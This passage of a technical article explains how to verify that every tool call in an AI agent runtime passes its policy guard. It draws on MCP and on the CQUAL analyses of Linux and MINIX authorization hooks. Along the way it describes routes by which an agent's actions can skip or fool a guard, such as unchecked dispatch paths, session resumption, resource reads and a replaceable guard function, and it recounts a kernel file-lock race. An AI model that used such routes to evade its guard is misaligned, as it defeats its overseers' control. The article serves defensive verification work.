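# Verifying that every tool call in an AI agent runtime passes its policy guard

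## What complete mediation means for an agent that calls tools

A computer system has complete mediation if a check precedes every controlled operation, on every path that leads to it. A controlled operation is one that must not run without a check, such as writing a file or sending a request over a network. This matters for AI agents because they act through tool calls. A language model produces text that names a tool and supplies arguments, and ordinary software runs the tool.

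That software is the agent runtime, also called a harness. It reads the model's output, runs tools and returns their results to the model. To restrict an agent, developers often add a guard to the runtime. The guard is code that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. However good its rules are, a guard has no effect on a code path that skips it, so developers who rely on one need a way to show that no such path exists.

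### From model output to effect

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to summarize a project's open bugs. The model outputs a request to call the tool `write_file` with the path `notes/bugs.md` and some text. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The runtime's parser turns the output into a record with a tool name and arguments, which is harder than it looks because model providers use different formats. *Metis* (2026), a design for a typed agent runtime, lists converting incompatible provider streams into ordered calls among a runtime's basic requirements, along with deciding whether a call is permitted before it takes effect, across different invocation routes.

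The guard compares the record with the policy (perhaps "this agent may write under `notes/`") and returns allow or deny. If the answer is allow, the record goes to the dispatcher, the part of the runtime that takes a named tool call and runs the matching code. The dispatcher usually looks the name up in a table of registered tools and calls the matching function. This is an indirect call, meaning that the program selects the target while it runs, so the string `write_file` need not appear anywhere in the dispatcher's source code. The tool then opens the file and writes to it through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel.

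A guard can also be placed further down this chain. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls during tool execution and evaluates each one before the kernel executes it. A denied operation therefore never takes effect, which software that reacts only after observing an event cannot ensure.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) compares tool calls to system calls because both are privileged operations with side effects on shared state. An ordinary program has to go through the kernel to write to disk, but a guard inside an agent runtime is typically one function among many in the same program. A programmer can therefore add a feature that reaches a tool without calling the guard.

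### What MCP adds

In many agents, the tools' code lies outside the runtime. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol that agent runtimes use to discover and call tools on servers. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host application, the clients it creates, and servers, with each client connected to exactly one server. The host keeps the conversation and is responsible for enforcing security policy and user consent. A client sends a `tools/list` message to learn which tools exist, and `tools/call` with a name and arguments to run one. Because the tool runs in another process, possibly on another company's machine, the controlled operation on the runtime's side is sending the `tools/call` message.

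MCP also adds paths and makes them less fixed. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list of tools to change over time, and a server can notify clients when it does, so the runtime's source code does not determine which tools the agent can reach. A server may also answer a `tools/call` by asking for more input, such as a user name. The client then sends the call again under a new identifier with the answers attached, so a single decision by the model leads to two messages, the second containing data that the first did not. The server's reply can also request a completion from the host's language model.

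Some effects involve no tool call. Servers can offer resources, such as files or database schemas, which a client fetches with a separate message, `resources/read`. The Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled" and resources as "application-driven", and its *Resources* (2026) allows a host to include resources in the model's context automatically. If a resource has a web address, the client may fetch it directly from the web. A guard that inspects only `tools/call` messages misses both kinds of read.

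The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification does not guarantee a check before a tool runs. It only recommends human confirmation, using the keyword SHOULD. A draft overview from the MCP project says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, and the document makes its keywords binding only when they are capitalized. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Son likewise finds nothing in the specification that requires a host to run a safety check before a tool.

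The MCP project's announcement of the July 2026 release candidate is more optimistic about one new route, interactive interfaces that a server supplies and the host displays. It concludes that every action a user starts there takes the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call, because these interfaces use the same message format as the rest of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The shared format makes that path easy to build, but whether a given host builds it depends on the host's code.

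### The principle and the reference monitor

The classic statement of complete mediation, from 1975, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. This applies during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. In an agent runtime, it would include the code that restores an interrupted session. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and skepticism about any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If authority changes, the system has to update its saved results.

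Both demands still apply to current designs. AgentBouncer caches its decisions and reuses them when the same request recurs during an agent run, so a developer would want to know whether anything a decision depends on can change before the run ends. The MCP guidance is stricter for tools that keep state, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The server gives the model an identifier for the cart, and the guidance advises servers with authenticated callers to validate the caller's authorization for that identifier on every call.

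Three years before that statement, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described a mechanism that would provide such checks. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write and run their own programs, and the study assumed that one of them might be hostile. Its central idea was the reference monitor, which validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized types of reference. Anderson set three requirements for an implementation:

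- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Complete mediation means that the guard is always invoked. Anderson notes that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By this reasoning, a tool in an agent runtime that can write files without a check is part of the guard.

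The other two requirements support the first. Running the guard provides little protection if an attacker can alter it. Son gives the example of a guard that the agent's process imports as a Python library, where one assignment can replace the checking function with one that lets everything through. This requires running code inside that process, which an agent can do only if some tool or flaw allows it. The guard must also be small enough for someone to verify that it works and that the system always invokes it. The study applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system performed input and output for the program with that confinement switched off. The operating system itself, if counted as the reference monitor, had 200,000 to 300,000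 instructions, too many to verify.

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) argued that attacking a system can reveal real flaws, but that its security remains unknown if the attackers find none. Reading all the code of an operating system was no more promising, since the study found no practical way to validate all the control paths in execution.

### Stating the property exactly

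To verify complete mediation, a person or a program needs a definition of what counts as an operation and what counts as a path.

Choosing the controlled operations is a design decision. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) defines them as a subset of the security-sensitive operations, chosen so that the rest can be reached only through them. This subset forms an interface where checks are sufficient. System calls are an obvious interface of this kind, but there is no obvious one inside a large program, so the developer has to find it. In an agent runtime, the candidates include the functions that implement tools, the functions that send MCP messages, and the system calls beneath both.

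An entry point is a place where execution can begin or outside input can start an action, such as the handler for a new model output. A path is a sequence of steps the program can take from an entry point to a controlled operation. Because a path can run through several functions, analysts usually begin with a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, and then look at the order of steps within each function.

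Now let E be the set of entry points and C the set of controlled operations, and for each operation c in C let obj(c) be the object on which it acts: the file it writes, or the request it sends. Complete mediation holds if

> For every c in C and every path v₀, v₁, …, vₙ with v₀ in E and vₙ = c, some vᵢ with i < n is a guard call on obj(c).

If we set aside the object, this becomes a question about graphs. A guard dominates an operation when every path from an entry point to the operation passes through the guard. Domination by one guard call is sufficient but not necessary, since a program may branch and call the guard separately on each branch. The general test is to delete all guard calls from the graph and search forward from the entry points. If the search still reaches a controlled operation, the path it took has no check.

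The guard must also check the same object that the operation uses. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) describes the difficulty of verifying this for the Linux kernel's hooks, the places in its code that call a guard. Source code analysis deals with variables, and a variable may refer to a different object by the time the program uses it. In an agent, if the model requests three tool calls at once and the runtime passes only the first to the guard, a guard call precedes all three operations, but two of them are never checked. Names can cause the same problem. Two MCP servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and a guard that identifies tools only by name could approve one while the dispatcher invokes the other.

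The problem can also arise from timing. In a check-to-use gap, or TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"), the object used is not the one that was checked. For example, the guard approves a write to `notes/bugs.md`, but another process replaces the file with a link to a configuration file before the tool opens it. Edwards and colleagues point out that interception at the system call boundary is open to such swaps, because the kernel may not use the object that the interceptor approved. Checks placed deeper, where the operation happens, avoid the swap but are harder to verify.

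### Whether a check runs, and whether it is any good

Complete mediation doesn't guarantee that the guard makes the right check or that the check gives the correct result. Zhang and colleagues distinguish complete mediation, which requires some authorization check before each controlled operation, from complete authorization, which requires the particular checks that the operation calls for. A runtime that checks whether an agent may read a file before writing to it mediates the write but doesn't properly authorize it. Even the right check can give a wrong result. For example, a guard may check for write permission, but a faulty pattern in its policy accepts `notes/../config` as a path under `notes/`. A developer measures this last kind of error by giving a guard harmful and harmless requests and counting its mistakes. Even a perfect score on such a test doesn't show whether the runtime always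 calls the guard.

A program that calls the guard, logs its decision and continues regardless also meets the definition above. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation from enforcement. Mediation means that the system is present, evaluates policy and produces a decision, while enforcement covers only the decisions that change what happens. For a guard that is supposed to block operations, the formal property should therefore also require that the controlled operation lie only on the branch that follows an "allow".

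### Why analyses approximate

No procedure can correctly decide complete mediation for every program. Suppose one existed. Take any program P that contains no controlled operation, and build a program Q that runs P and then writes a file without calling the guard. Q violates complete mediation exactly when P halts, so the procedure could decide whether any such P halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. It may still be possible to prove complete mediation for a particular runtime, which is one reason to keep the runtime small.

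The search described above is easy once a graph exists, but it is hard to build a graph that matches what the program can do. An analyst who does not know which tool an indirect call will reach can draw an edge to every registered tool. The graph then contains all the real paths and probably some impossible ones, which produce false positives (warnings where no check is missing). Leaving out the uncertain edges reduces these warnings but also removes real paths, which produces false negatives (missing checks that the analysis fails to report).

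A sound analysis has no false negatives, provided its stated assumptions hold, so under those assumptions a result with no warnings amounts to a proof. Edwards and colleagues say that static analysis, which examines source code without running it, can cover all *type-safe* execution paths. This excludes code that evades its language's type system. They also warn that cautious analyses may produce an unreasonable number of false positives, and someone has to spend time on each warning. The alternative is to run the program and record what happens. This is simpler, and the recorded paths are certain to be possible, but it covers only the code and inputs that the tests exercise.

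### A small example runtime

The short, invented runtime below has five routes to an effect. The listing omits error handling, the outer loop that repeats turns, and the code that saves sessions.

```python
def run_turn(session):
    call = parse(model(session.messages))
    if guard(call, session.policy):
        result = dispatch(call, session)
        session.messages.append(result)

def dispatch(call, session):
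    tool = TOOLS[call.name]
    return tool(session, **call.args)

def resume(saved_file):
    session = load(saved_file)
    if session.pending:
        dispatch(session.pending, session)
    run_turn(session)

def delegate(session, task):             # a tool
    child = Session(task, policy=session.policy)
    run_turn(child)
    return child.messages[-1]

def save_page(session, url, path):       # a tool
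    text = fetch(session, url)
    return write_file(session, path, text)

def attach(session, uri):
    session.messages.append(mcp.read_resource(uri))
```

The entry points are `run_turn`, `resume` and `attach`. The table `TOOLS` holds `write_file`, `fetch`, `delegate` and `save_page`. It also holds one function for each tool that a connected MCP server lists, and each of these functions sends the `tools/call` message for its tool. The controlled operations are the file write inside `write_file`, the network request inside `fetch`, and the messages that the `mcp` client sends to call a tool or read a resource. The guard compares a call's tool name and arguments with the session's policy.

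An ordinary tool call starts in `run_turn`, with a new output from the model. A resumed session starts in `resume`, which loads a file from disk. If the file contains a pending call, one that had not finished when the program last stopped, `resume` hands it to the dispatcher before the next turn begins. The model creates a sub-agent by calling `delegate`, which creates a second session with its own task and a copy of the parent's policy, and runs a turn of it. The tool `save_page` downloads and stores a web page by calling two other tools, `fetch` and `write_file`, directly as functions. The fifth route, the resource read, starts when the user, or a rule in the application, adds a document to the conversation. The user interface calls `attach`, and the client sends `resources/read` and appends the contents to the messages sent to the model on the next turn.

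## Type checking of authorization hooks in Linux and MINIX

In the Linux kernel, as in the small runtime above, one guard has to cover many routes to an effect. Calls to the guard are scattered through the code for files, processes and networking, and a programmer who adds a feature can leave one out. Zhang and colleagues searched for such omissions with a type checker, a tool similar to the part of a compiler that catches mismatched data. Four years later, another group applied the method to MINIX, a smaller operating system, and found that an analyst can accidentally suppress the tool's warnings.

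### Hooks in the Linux kernel

Several projects had written stronger access controls for Linux as separate sets of kernel changes, and security experts disagreed about which was right. After the US National Security Agency presented its version, SELinux, to the kernel's developers, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, favored a general framework that would let users load the design they preferred. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) described the resulting framework, LSM, which joined the mainstream kernel in December 2003.

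LSM separates the rules from the places that apply them. The rules are in a loadable module and the hooks are in the kernel. Just before kernel code accesses an internal object, such as an open file or a network packet, a hook calls a function in the module and passes it the object. The module allows the access or returns an error code, and in the second case the kernel code has to stop and hand the error back to the program that made the request. The code for `lseek`, which moves the position of the next read or write in a file, looks roughly like this:

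```c
file = fget(fd);                              /* find the open file */
err = security_ops->file_ops->llseek(file);   /* the hook */
if (err) goto bad;
pos = llseek(file, offset, whence);           /* the operation */
```

The program identifies the file by a number, the file descriptor `fd`, and `fget` turns that number into a pointer to the kernel's record of the open file.

Wright and colleagues rejected intercepting system calls, although it would have been easier because a module could do it without changing the kernel. Such a guard is open to races, may have to duplicate the kernel's lookup code, and may lack the context for a decision. By the time an LSM hook runs, the kernel has translated names and numbers into objects. LSM has a hook in the kernel's general function for checking permissions, but that hook doesn't receive the name of a new file or the type of operation. The designers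 therefore added a more specific hook to the function that makes directories, just before the call that creates the directory.

This precision leaves no single place to inspect. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), a proposal to apply the LSM design to software that serves language models, lists the kernel's duties: to give the module the correct process and object for every decision, to call the module each time a mediated operation comes up, and to proceed only after receiving permission. All of this depends on kernel code outside the module, where a hook runs only if a developer has put it on the path. Wright and colleagues had booted and used LSM kernels but had not tested them systematically, although other members of the project had developed procedures for doing so.

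### Turning a missing check into a type error

C compilers already use types to catch a related kind of mistake. If a function expects a pointer to a file and receives a pointer to a process, the compiler reports the mismatch before the program runs. CQUAL, the tool that Zhang and colleagues chose, extends this checking by letting an analyst attach labels, called type qualifiers, to C types. C's built-in `const`, which marks data that code may not change, is one such qualifier. CQUAL's theory comes from *A Theory of Type Qualifiers* (Foster, Fahndrich and Aiken, 1999), which treats qualifiers as a form of subtyping and models how they flow through a program.

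Zhang and colleagues needed only two qualifiers. A pointer is `$unchecked` if no hook has authorized the object it refers to, and `$checked` if one has. A short configuration entry relates them:

```
partial order { $checked < $unchecked }
```

This is a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. With two elements the ordering just means that checked is a subtype of unchecked. A function that accepts unchecked files also accepts checked ones, while a function that requires a checked file rejects an unchecked one:

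```c
void write_data(struct file * $checked f);

void save(struct file * $unchecked f) {
    write_data(f);             /* type error */
}
```

There was an obstacle. Complete mediation concerns order, since the check has to come first, and the version of CQUAL available in 2002 was flow-insensitive: a variable had one type throughout its scope, so a hook couldn't change `f` from unchecked to checked halfway through a function. Johnson and Wagner (2004), in *Finding User/Kernel Pointer Bugs With Type Inference*, who used CQUAL to find kernel code that mishandles memory addresses supplied by user programs, considered it impossible to check ordering properties with the tool. Zhang and colleagues got around the limitation by introducing a second variable after each hook:

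```c
void save(struct file * $unchecked f) {
    if (authorize(f)) return;                 /* nonzero: denied */
    struct file * $checked ok = (struct file * $checked) f;
    write_data(ok);                           /* accepted */
}
```

After the cast in the third line, CQUAL treats the object as checked. This turns a property about the order of operations into one about data flow, which CQUAL can verify, provided that no execution path reaches the line defining `ok` without first running the hook.

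### The seven steps

Before running the tool, the team chose twelve kinds of kernel data to protect: files, inodes (the kernel's records of files on disk), superblocks (records of whole file systems), tasks, modules, network devices, sockets, network buffers, messages between processes, message queues, semaphores and shared memory. Any read or write of a field in one of these structures counted as a controlled operation. The analysis then followed seven steps for each variable that referred to one of these structures.

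1. Find the function in which the variable originates. A modified version of GCC, the standard Linux compiler, printed the location of every local variable of a controlled type, and scripts marked each one `$unchecked`.
2. Find the controlled operations on the variable and the functions that contain them. GCC reported every access to a field. If the object had arrived as a function's parameter, a script marked that parameter `$checked`.
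3. Find the function that authorizes the object. A script inserted the new variable after the hook and substituted it for the old one on the lines below.
4. Verify that operations inside the authorizing function come after the hook. An operation on any local variable other than an inserted one produced a warning.
5. Verify that no assignment puts a different object into the variable between the hook and the operation. CQUAL reports an assignment of an unchecked value to a checked variable.
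6. Determine the paths through function calls that lead from the variable's origin to its controlled operations.
7. Verify that every one of those paths contains a hook.

CQUAL carries out the last two steps together, by inference. The scripts left most other parameters without a qualifier, and CQUAL worked out their types from the calls. If a function creates an unchecked pointer and passes it to a second function, which passes it to a third, CQUAL infers that the parameters receiving it are unchecked too. If the pointer reaches a parameter marked `$checked` without first passing through a hook, the types conflict and CQUAL reports an error.

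Inference also works for a common form of indirect call. To delete a file, the kernel looks up the `unlink` function in a table belonging to the file system, much as a dispatcher looks up a tool. Zhang and colleagues put the qualifier on the table entry's declaration, so the caller must supply a checked object whichever function the kernel finds there at run time.

The script inserted variables according to line order, but code does not always run from top to bottom. The team therefore had GCC build a control-flow graph of each authorizing function and test two conditions: no jump goes from below the hook to above it, and every path from above the hook to below it executes the hook. Most hooks met both conditions, and the team handled the exceptions manually. As the team describes the method, it checks mediation but not enforcement, because a function could call the hook, ignore a refusal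 and still have its object treated as checked.

### Requiring more than one check

The same machinery can test for complete authorization, in which each operation requires particular checks. This takes one qualifier for each kind of check and another for each required combination. With a read check and a write check, the lattice has four elements:

```
partial order {
    $rw_ok < $r_ok
    $rw_ok < $w_ok
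    $r_ok  < $unchecked
    $w_ok  < $unchecked
}
```

An object that has passed both the read and write checks can go to a function that requires only one of them. An object that has passed only the read check can't go to a function that requires `$rw_ok`, and `$r_ok` and `$w_ok` can't substitute for each other. Zhang and colleagues give file deletion as a real case. The kernel has to check that the process may traverse the directory, write to it, and remove this file from it, so the `unlink` entry in the table requires a qualifier that represents all three checks.

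The qualifiers can't show which checks an operation should have. Those requirements came from a tool that records authorizations in a running kernel. Any mistake in them would carry over into the lattice, and CQUAL would then enforce the wrong rule.

### 524 type errors

The team analyzed four subsystems of Linux 2.4.9 with the LSM changes of September 4, 2001. CQUAL reported 524 type errors, counting each distinct chain of calls that ended in a conflict:

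| Subsystem | Type errors | After removal of "safe" functions | Controlled variables involved in errors at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 | 10% |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 | 9% |
| Networking | 431 | 73 | 22% |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| Total | 524 | 126 | |

Most of these warnings were false positives. The main cause was the broad definition of a controlled operation, which required authorization even for initializing a structure or counting its users. For example, the function `iput` lowers the count of users of an inode and releases the inode when the count reaches zero. Many call chains ended there, and each produced a warning. The researchers listed the functions where the chains ended and manually marked as "safe" those that needed no authorization. Removing the safe functions from the set of controlled operations eliminated about 75%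 of the warnings. Of the 398 warnings eliminated, 358 were in networking.

This sorted warnings efficiently, because one decision about a function settles every chain that ends in it. It also made the result depend on those decisions. If someone later adds a sensitive write to a "safe" function, the analysis will not report an unchecked path to that function. Zhang and colleagues expected the list to stay fairly stable, but said someone would have to check for each new kernel release that the functions had not changed, or that the changes did not affect their purpose.

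Some of the warnings concerned file accesses that reading the system call code would not reveal. When a program crashes, the kernel can write its memory to a file for debugging. The kernel checks the creation of this file but not the later seeks and writes, even though a user program needs authorization for each of those. Another warning concerned memory-mapped files, which a program reads as if they were ordinary memory. The kernel fetches a page from the file when the program first accesses it, and this code has no hook. A process that has mapped a file can therefore keep reading it after an administrator changes the file's security attributes. The LSM developers replied that the check on each read was optional and applied only to files that were not memory-mapped, and they documented the exception.

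The type checker found an inconsistency in the kernel, which checks every ordinary read but no memory-mapped read. This is a missing check only if the hooks are meant to cover mapped reads, so the developers had to decide which behavior they wanted.

The remaining 126 errors were not all vulnerabilities, and the team had not fully explained them. Some arose because code checked one record and then used another reached through it, and CQUAL couldn't infer that authorization carries over. The researchers had also not finished examining operations that the kernel starts itself. Their abstract describes the method as able "to verify complete mediation of operations on key kernel data structures", but for Linux 2.4.9 it only produced a much shorter list of places where mediation remained unproven.

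### The file that the kernel looked up twice

At least one of the errors was exploitable. It was in the code that lets a program lock a file so that other programs don't change it at the same time. The function `sys_fcntl` looked up the file from its descriptor and called the hook. It then passed the descriptor, not the file it had found, to `fcntl_setlk`, which looked the file up again before locking it. An attacker could change what the descriptor meant between the two lookups:

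1. A program opens its own file as descriptor 3 and a target file, which it may only read, as descriptor 4. It asks the kernel to lock descriptor 3.
2. The kernel looks up descriptor 3, finds the program's own file and calls the hook, which allows the lock.
3. A second thread of the same program makes descriptor 3 refer to the target file.
4. The kernel looks up descriptor 3 again, finds the target file and locks it.

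The window between the lookups was small, but the attacker could widen it. Before the second lookup, the kernel reads details of the requested lock from the program's memory. If the attacker ensures that the page holding those details isn't loaded, the kernel must wait for it to load, and the second thread can act in the meantime. The consequences could be serious because `login` and `su`, which users run to sign in or switch accounts, both try to lock a file that anyone may read.

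Linux without LSM did not have this flaw because its own validation came after the second lookup, while the LSM hook ran only before it. Wright and colleagues had placed hooks inside the kernel partly to avoid gaps between check and use, but this one still arose because the code looked up the same number twice.

CQUAL reported the error because the second lookup stored its result in a new local variable, which the scripts had marked unchecked, and the hook had authorized a different variable. The analysis didn't require a model of how an attacker could change the descriptor. Zhang and colleagues point out that recording a running kernel would probably have missed the flaw, because ordinary programs don't switch descriptors during a request and both lookups would have returned the same file.

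They posted a fix to the LSM mailing list, and later kernels included it. In the same month, Wright (2002), in *[PATCH] 2.5.3-pre3 fcntl_[gs]etlk\*, cleanup* proposed removing the second lookup and passing the file already found. He described the extra lookup as unnecessary and did not mention the race. Unlike adding another check, this change closes the gap by leaving only one object to check and use.

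The file lock hook needed other corrections. Wilcox, in *[PATCH] LSM file locking patch is bogus*, found that one function passed the hook the caller's original lock command instead of the translated command that the kernel would carry out. He also added a call to the hook for leases, a type of lock it had not covered.

More than twenty years later, the same function had a different problem. If a program closed a file while locking it, `fcntl_setlk` tried to remove the lock it had just created, but a security module could allow the creation and refuse the removal (NVD's *CVE-2024-41012*, 2024). This time the check was present, but the kernel could not handle a denial at that point. The developer who fixed the function then had to issue a second fix because he had missed a duplicate of the code for 32-bit kernels, as he explains in OSV's *CVE-2024-41020* (2024).

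Linux developers are also still adding hooks, and the change history of the framework's *lsm_hooks.h* file lists new ones in April 2026. An analysis that a developer can repeat after each change is therefore more useful than a single careful reading of the code. On a 2002 computer, Zhang and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for the compiler runs, one minute for the scripts and ten minutes for CQUAL. They repeated the process on Linux 2.4.18 with little manual work beyond sorting the false positives.

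### What the Linux analysis could miss

CQUAL's type inference is sound in theory, but Zhang and colleagues identify three ways their use of it could fail to detect a missing check.

One is a consequence of how inference works. CQUAL looks for some choice of qualifiers that makes the whole program consistent. A value without a qualifier is an unknown, and the tool is free to fill it in with whatever avoids a conflict. Suppose a function receives a checked inode in the variable `node` and then replaces it:

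```c
void update(struct inode * $checked node, struct dentry *entry) {
    node = entry->d_inode;     /* a different inode, never checked */
    change(node);              /* requires $checked: no error */
}
```

The structure member `entry->d_inode` has no qualifier. Because the code assigns it to a checked variable, CQUAL infers that it is checked too and accepts the call. Explicit type casts caused the same problem, so the team wrote a script to mark them as unchecked. They knew of a similar fix for structure members but had not implemented it, so this source of false negatives remained in the published results.

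The scripts also ignored global variables, which any function can use without receiving them as parameters. These made up less than 2% of the controlled objects, which limits the number of places someone would have to inspect by hand. But the percentage is a poor measure of the danger, since one unchecked route is enough to bypass authorization.

The remaining assumption is that the twelve data types form an interface through which programs reach all the sensitive data in the kernel. If a bug let code reach that data another way, the analysis would have no controlled operation to flag as an error. Zhang and colleagues call this a separate verification problem, beyond the scope of their paper.

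Johnson and Wagner explain that CQUAL itself also assumes that programs have no buffer overflows (writes past the end of allotted memory), and that it ignores assembly code embedded in C. It also needs the entire program as input, because analyzing one file alone omits the qualifiers that other files would supply.

### Checks without functions in MINIX

In 2006, Fraser, Petroni and Arbaugh repeated the experiment with a better tool on a smaller system, MINIX 3 (*Applying Flow-sensitive CQUAL to Verify MINIX Authorization Check Placement*). MINIX 3 has a microkernel, a very small core that leaves most services to separate processes called servers. The researchers analyzed three servers in version 3.1.1: the data store, the process manager and the file system. These make most of the authorization decisions expected of a Unix-like system.

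By then CQUAL had become flow-sensitive, so a variable's type could change from one point in the program to another. After a successful check, CQUAL could treat the same pointer as checked, without a second variable or a separate argument about control flow. If a function skipped the check when a flag was set, CQUAL analyzed both values of the flag and reported the unchecked operation that followed.

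CQUAL analyzed the code, about 25,000 lines, in less than three seconds, but preparing it took much longer. Fraser and colleagues added 873 annotations by automatic text replacement and another 198 by hand. Johnson and Wagner needed only 287 for their analyses of the Linux kernel, one of which covered about 300,000 lines, because they annotated function declarations and relied on type inference for the rest of the code.

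MINIX rarely offered that opportunity. In the convenient case, a program has one function that performs the check and another that performs the operation, and the analyst annotates both declarations once. None of the 23 services that the team annotated had this form. In four, the operation was in a function of its own but the check was an ordinary comparison in the surrounding code. In the other 19, both were ordinary code. The part of the file system that changes a file's permissions looks something like this:

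```c
inode * $unchecked node = find(path);
if (user->id != node->owner) return -1;    /* the check */
change_type(node, inode * $checked);       /* annotation */
assert_type(node, inode * $checked);       /* annotation */
node->mode = new_mode;                     /* the operation */
```

A person has to identify the comparison that serves as the authorization check and write `change_type` after it, then identify the assignment that needs authorization and write `assert_type` before it. In 11 of the 19 services, the two annotations were on adjacent lines, so whoever placed them had already seen that the check comes first, and running CQUAL added almost nothing. CQUAL was more useful in functions with loops and branches between the check and the operation.

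The manual reading uncovered one flaw, which Fraser and colleagues noticed while deciding where to put annotations. To start a program for a user, the process manager took on that user's identity, checked whether the user could execute the named file, returned to its full privileges and opened the file by name. Between the check and the opening, an attacker could use a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, to redirect the name to a prohibited file. Nobody could exploit this in MINIX 3.1.1 because it did not yet support symbolic links, but its developers planned to add them in the next release. The researchers think CQUAL might have detected the flaw if the check and the operation had been separate functions.

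### How an omitted annotation silenced the tool

The team's most useful result came from a mistake. They had marked the function that sends a signal to a process as requiring a checked argument, and the variable that refers to the process as unchecked. They had not yet annotated any of the checks. At this stage an analyst may expect an error at every call to the function, and can use the errors as a list of places to examine. One call did not appear on the list. It was inside a loop of roughly this form:

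```c
process * $unchecked p;
for (p = &table[0]; p < &table[END]; p++) {
    /* tests that skip some processes */
    send_signal(p, sig);       /* requires $checked: no error */
}
```

The loop first assigns `&table[0]`, which has no qualifier, to `p`. Flow-sensitive CQUAL lets an assignment replace a variable's type, so it ignored the declaration's `$unchecked` from then on. The call to `send_signal` required a checked pointer, and `p` no longer had a conflicting qualifier, so CQUAL inferred that `p` was checked. Fraser and colleagues found the call only later, by reading the code.

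The loop did contain an authorization check, so the omission hid no vulnerability. But CQUAL would also have reported no error if a programmer had left that check out. The fix was to add another annotation inside the loop, stating again that `p` was unchecked. To know that this annotation was needed, an analyst had to search the source code for intervening assignments, which is the sort of reading that the tool was supposed to replace.

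The structure member in the Linux study had the same weakness. In both cases, a value had no qualifier, so the type checker could not connect an unchecked object to the operation that used it. The flow-sensitive version removed the need for extra variables but introduced a new way for information to be lost in ordinary assignments.

### A safer default

Fraser and colleagues call CQUAL "insecure by default" because it reports no errors for a correct C program that has no annotations. They consider this reasonable for a general tool, since programmers are unlikely to use one that requires them to annotate everything first. For authorization checks, they propose a special mode that reports the maximum number of errors when a program has no annotations.

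In this mode, CQUAL would treat variables, constants and function declarations without annotations as potential problems, and the analyst would add annotations only to resolve them. A forgotten annotation would produce a false positive, which someone would investigate. The authors suggest building this into the part of CQUAL that reads source code, or creating a separate language for describing where annotations belong. They draw on the 1975 paper that contains the classic statement of complete mediation and also recommends secure defaults. In an agent runtime, the same default would require a checked call for each newly registered tool until a developer decided otherwise.

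The proposed mode would create extra work, and the Linux study gives some idea of how much. Zhang and colleagues automatically treated every access to a field of their chosen types as a controlled operation, which is close to a secure default for that part of the problem. They got 524 errors, most of them false, and then had to decide which functions were safe. Fraser and colleagues compiled their list of checks from the Unix standard and its manual pages and selected many of the operations by hand. This avoids warnings about trivial accesses, but it also produces no warning for an operation the analyst overlooks. Fraser and colleagues did not build the proposed mode and left open whether people would find it usable.

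The noisy default seems the better choice for a guard whose failure could do serious harm. An unnecessary warning takes someone's time, but it is visible, whereas an omitted annotation looks the same as a successful check.

### What a clean result establishes

CQUAL represents a program as a graph in which an edge connects two places if a value, and therefore a qualifier, can flow from one to the other. Let S be the set of places that someone has marked as unchecked, and T the set of places marked as requiring a checked value. An error is a path through this graph from a member of S to a member of T. A clean result means that

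> for every s in S and every t in T, the graph contains no path from s to t.

If S or T is empty, the statement is true of any program, even one with no authorization checks. This is why CQUAL accepts code that has no annotations. Removing a place from S or T can only remove reported errors. By contrast, an annotation that marks a check cuts a path, so leaving one out usually produces a false positive. Marking a check where none exists hides an error, and so does wrongly listing a function as safe.

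When a sound tool finds no errors in incompletely annotated code, it therefore proves only that no unchecked object flows from the marked origins to the marked operations, provided that the marked checks are real and the tool's other assumptions hold. This is narrower than complete mediation because it doesn't cover operations that nobody marked. The proportion of annotated code is also not a reliable measure of confidence in complete mediation, because the unmarked places are not a random sample. They tend to be the ones that people and scripts found hard to recognize.

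Even this narrower claim is useful. Johnson and Wagner compared CQUAL with MECA, a tool that accepts false negatives to reduce false positives. MECA missed six of eight kernel bugs that CQUAL found and that were also present in the version MECA analyzed. They also found that one warning can hide another, because CQUAL shows only a selection of the error paths to keep its output readable. Their analysis of the whole kernel failed to report a bug that an analysis of separate files had caught. A short list of warnings therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the program has no errors, and an analyst has to resolve the reported errors and rerun the tool until it reports none.

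The experience with MINIX also suggests a simple test of the annotations. Before marking any checks, the analyst runs the tool and compares its errors with an independent list of every call to a controlled operation. If the operations are functions, a text search can produce this list. With no checks marked, every call that handles an outside request should produce an error. If one doesn't, a qualifier is missing. This test would have caught the call in the signal loop. It can't reveal an operation that is absent from both lists, so someone still has to decide what belongs in T.

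## Recording authorizations in a running kernel

CQUAL can enforce a rule about which checks an operation needs, but someone has to supply the rule. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from an earlier tool, built by their group at IBM, that records the checks Linux makes while it runs. Jaeger announced the first prototype to the LSM developers in *LSM verification tools* in January 2002, and Edwards and colleagues published the method later that year.

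Edwards and colleagues assumed that the developers had already put most hooks in the right places, so the method doesn't need a list of correct checks. On that assumption, if an operation usually follows a certain check but sometimes runs without it, the missing check is probably a mistake.

### What the tool records

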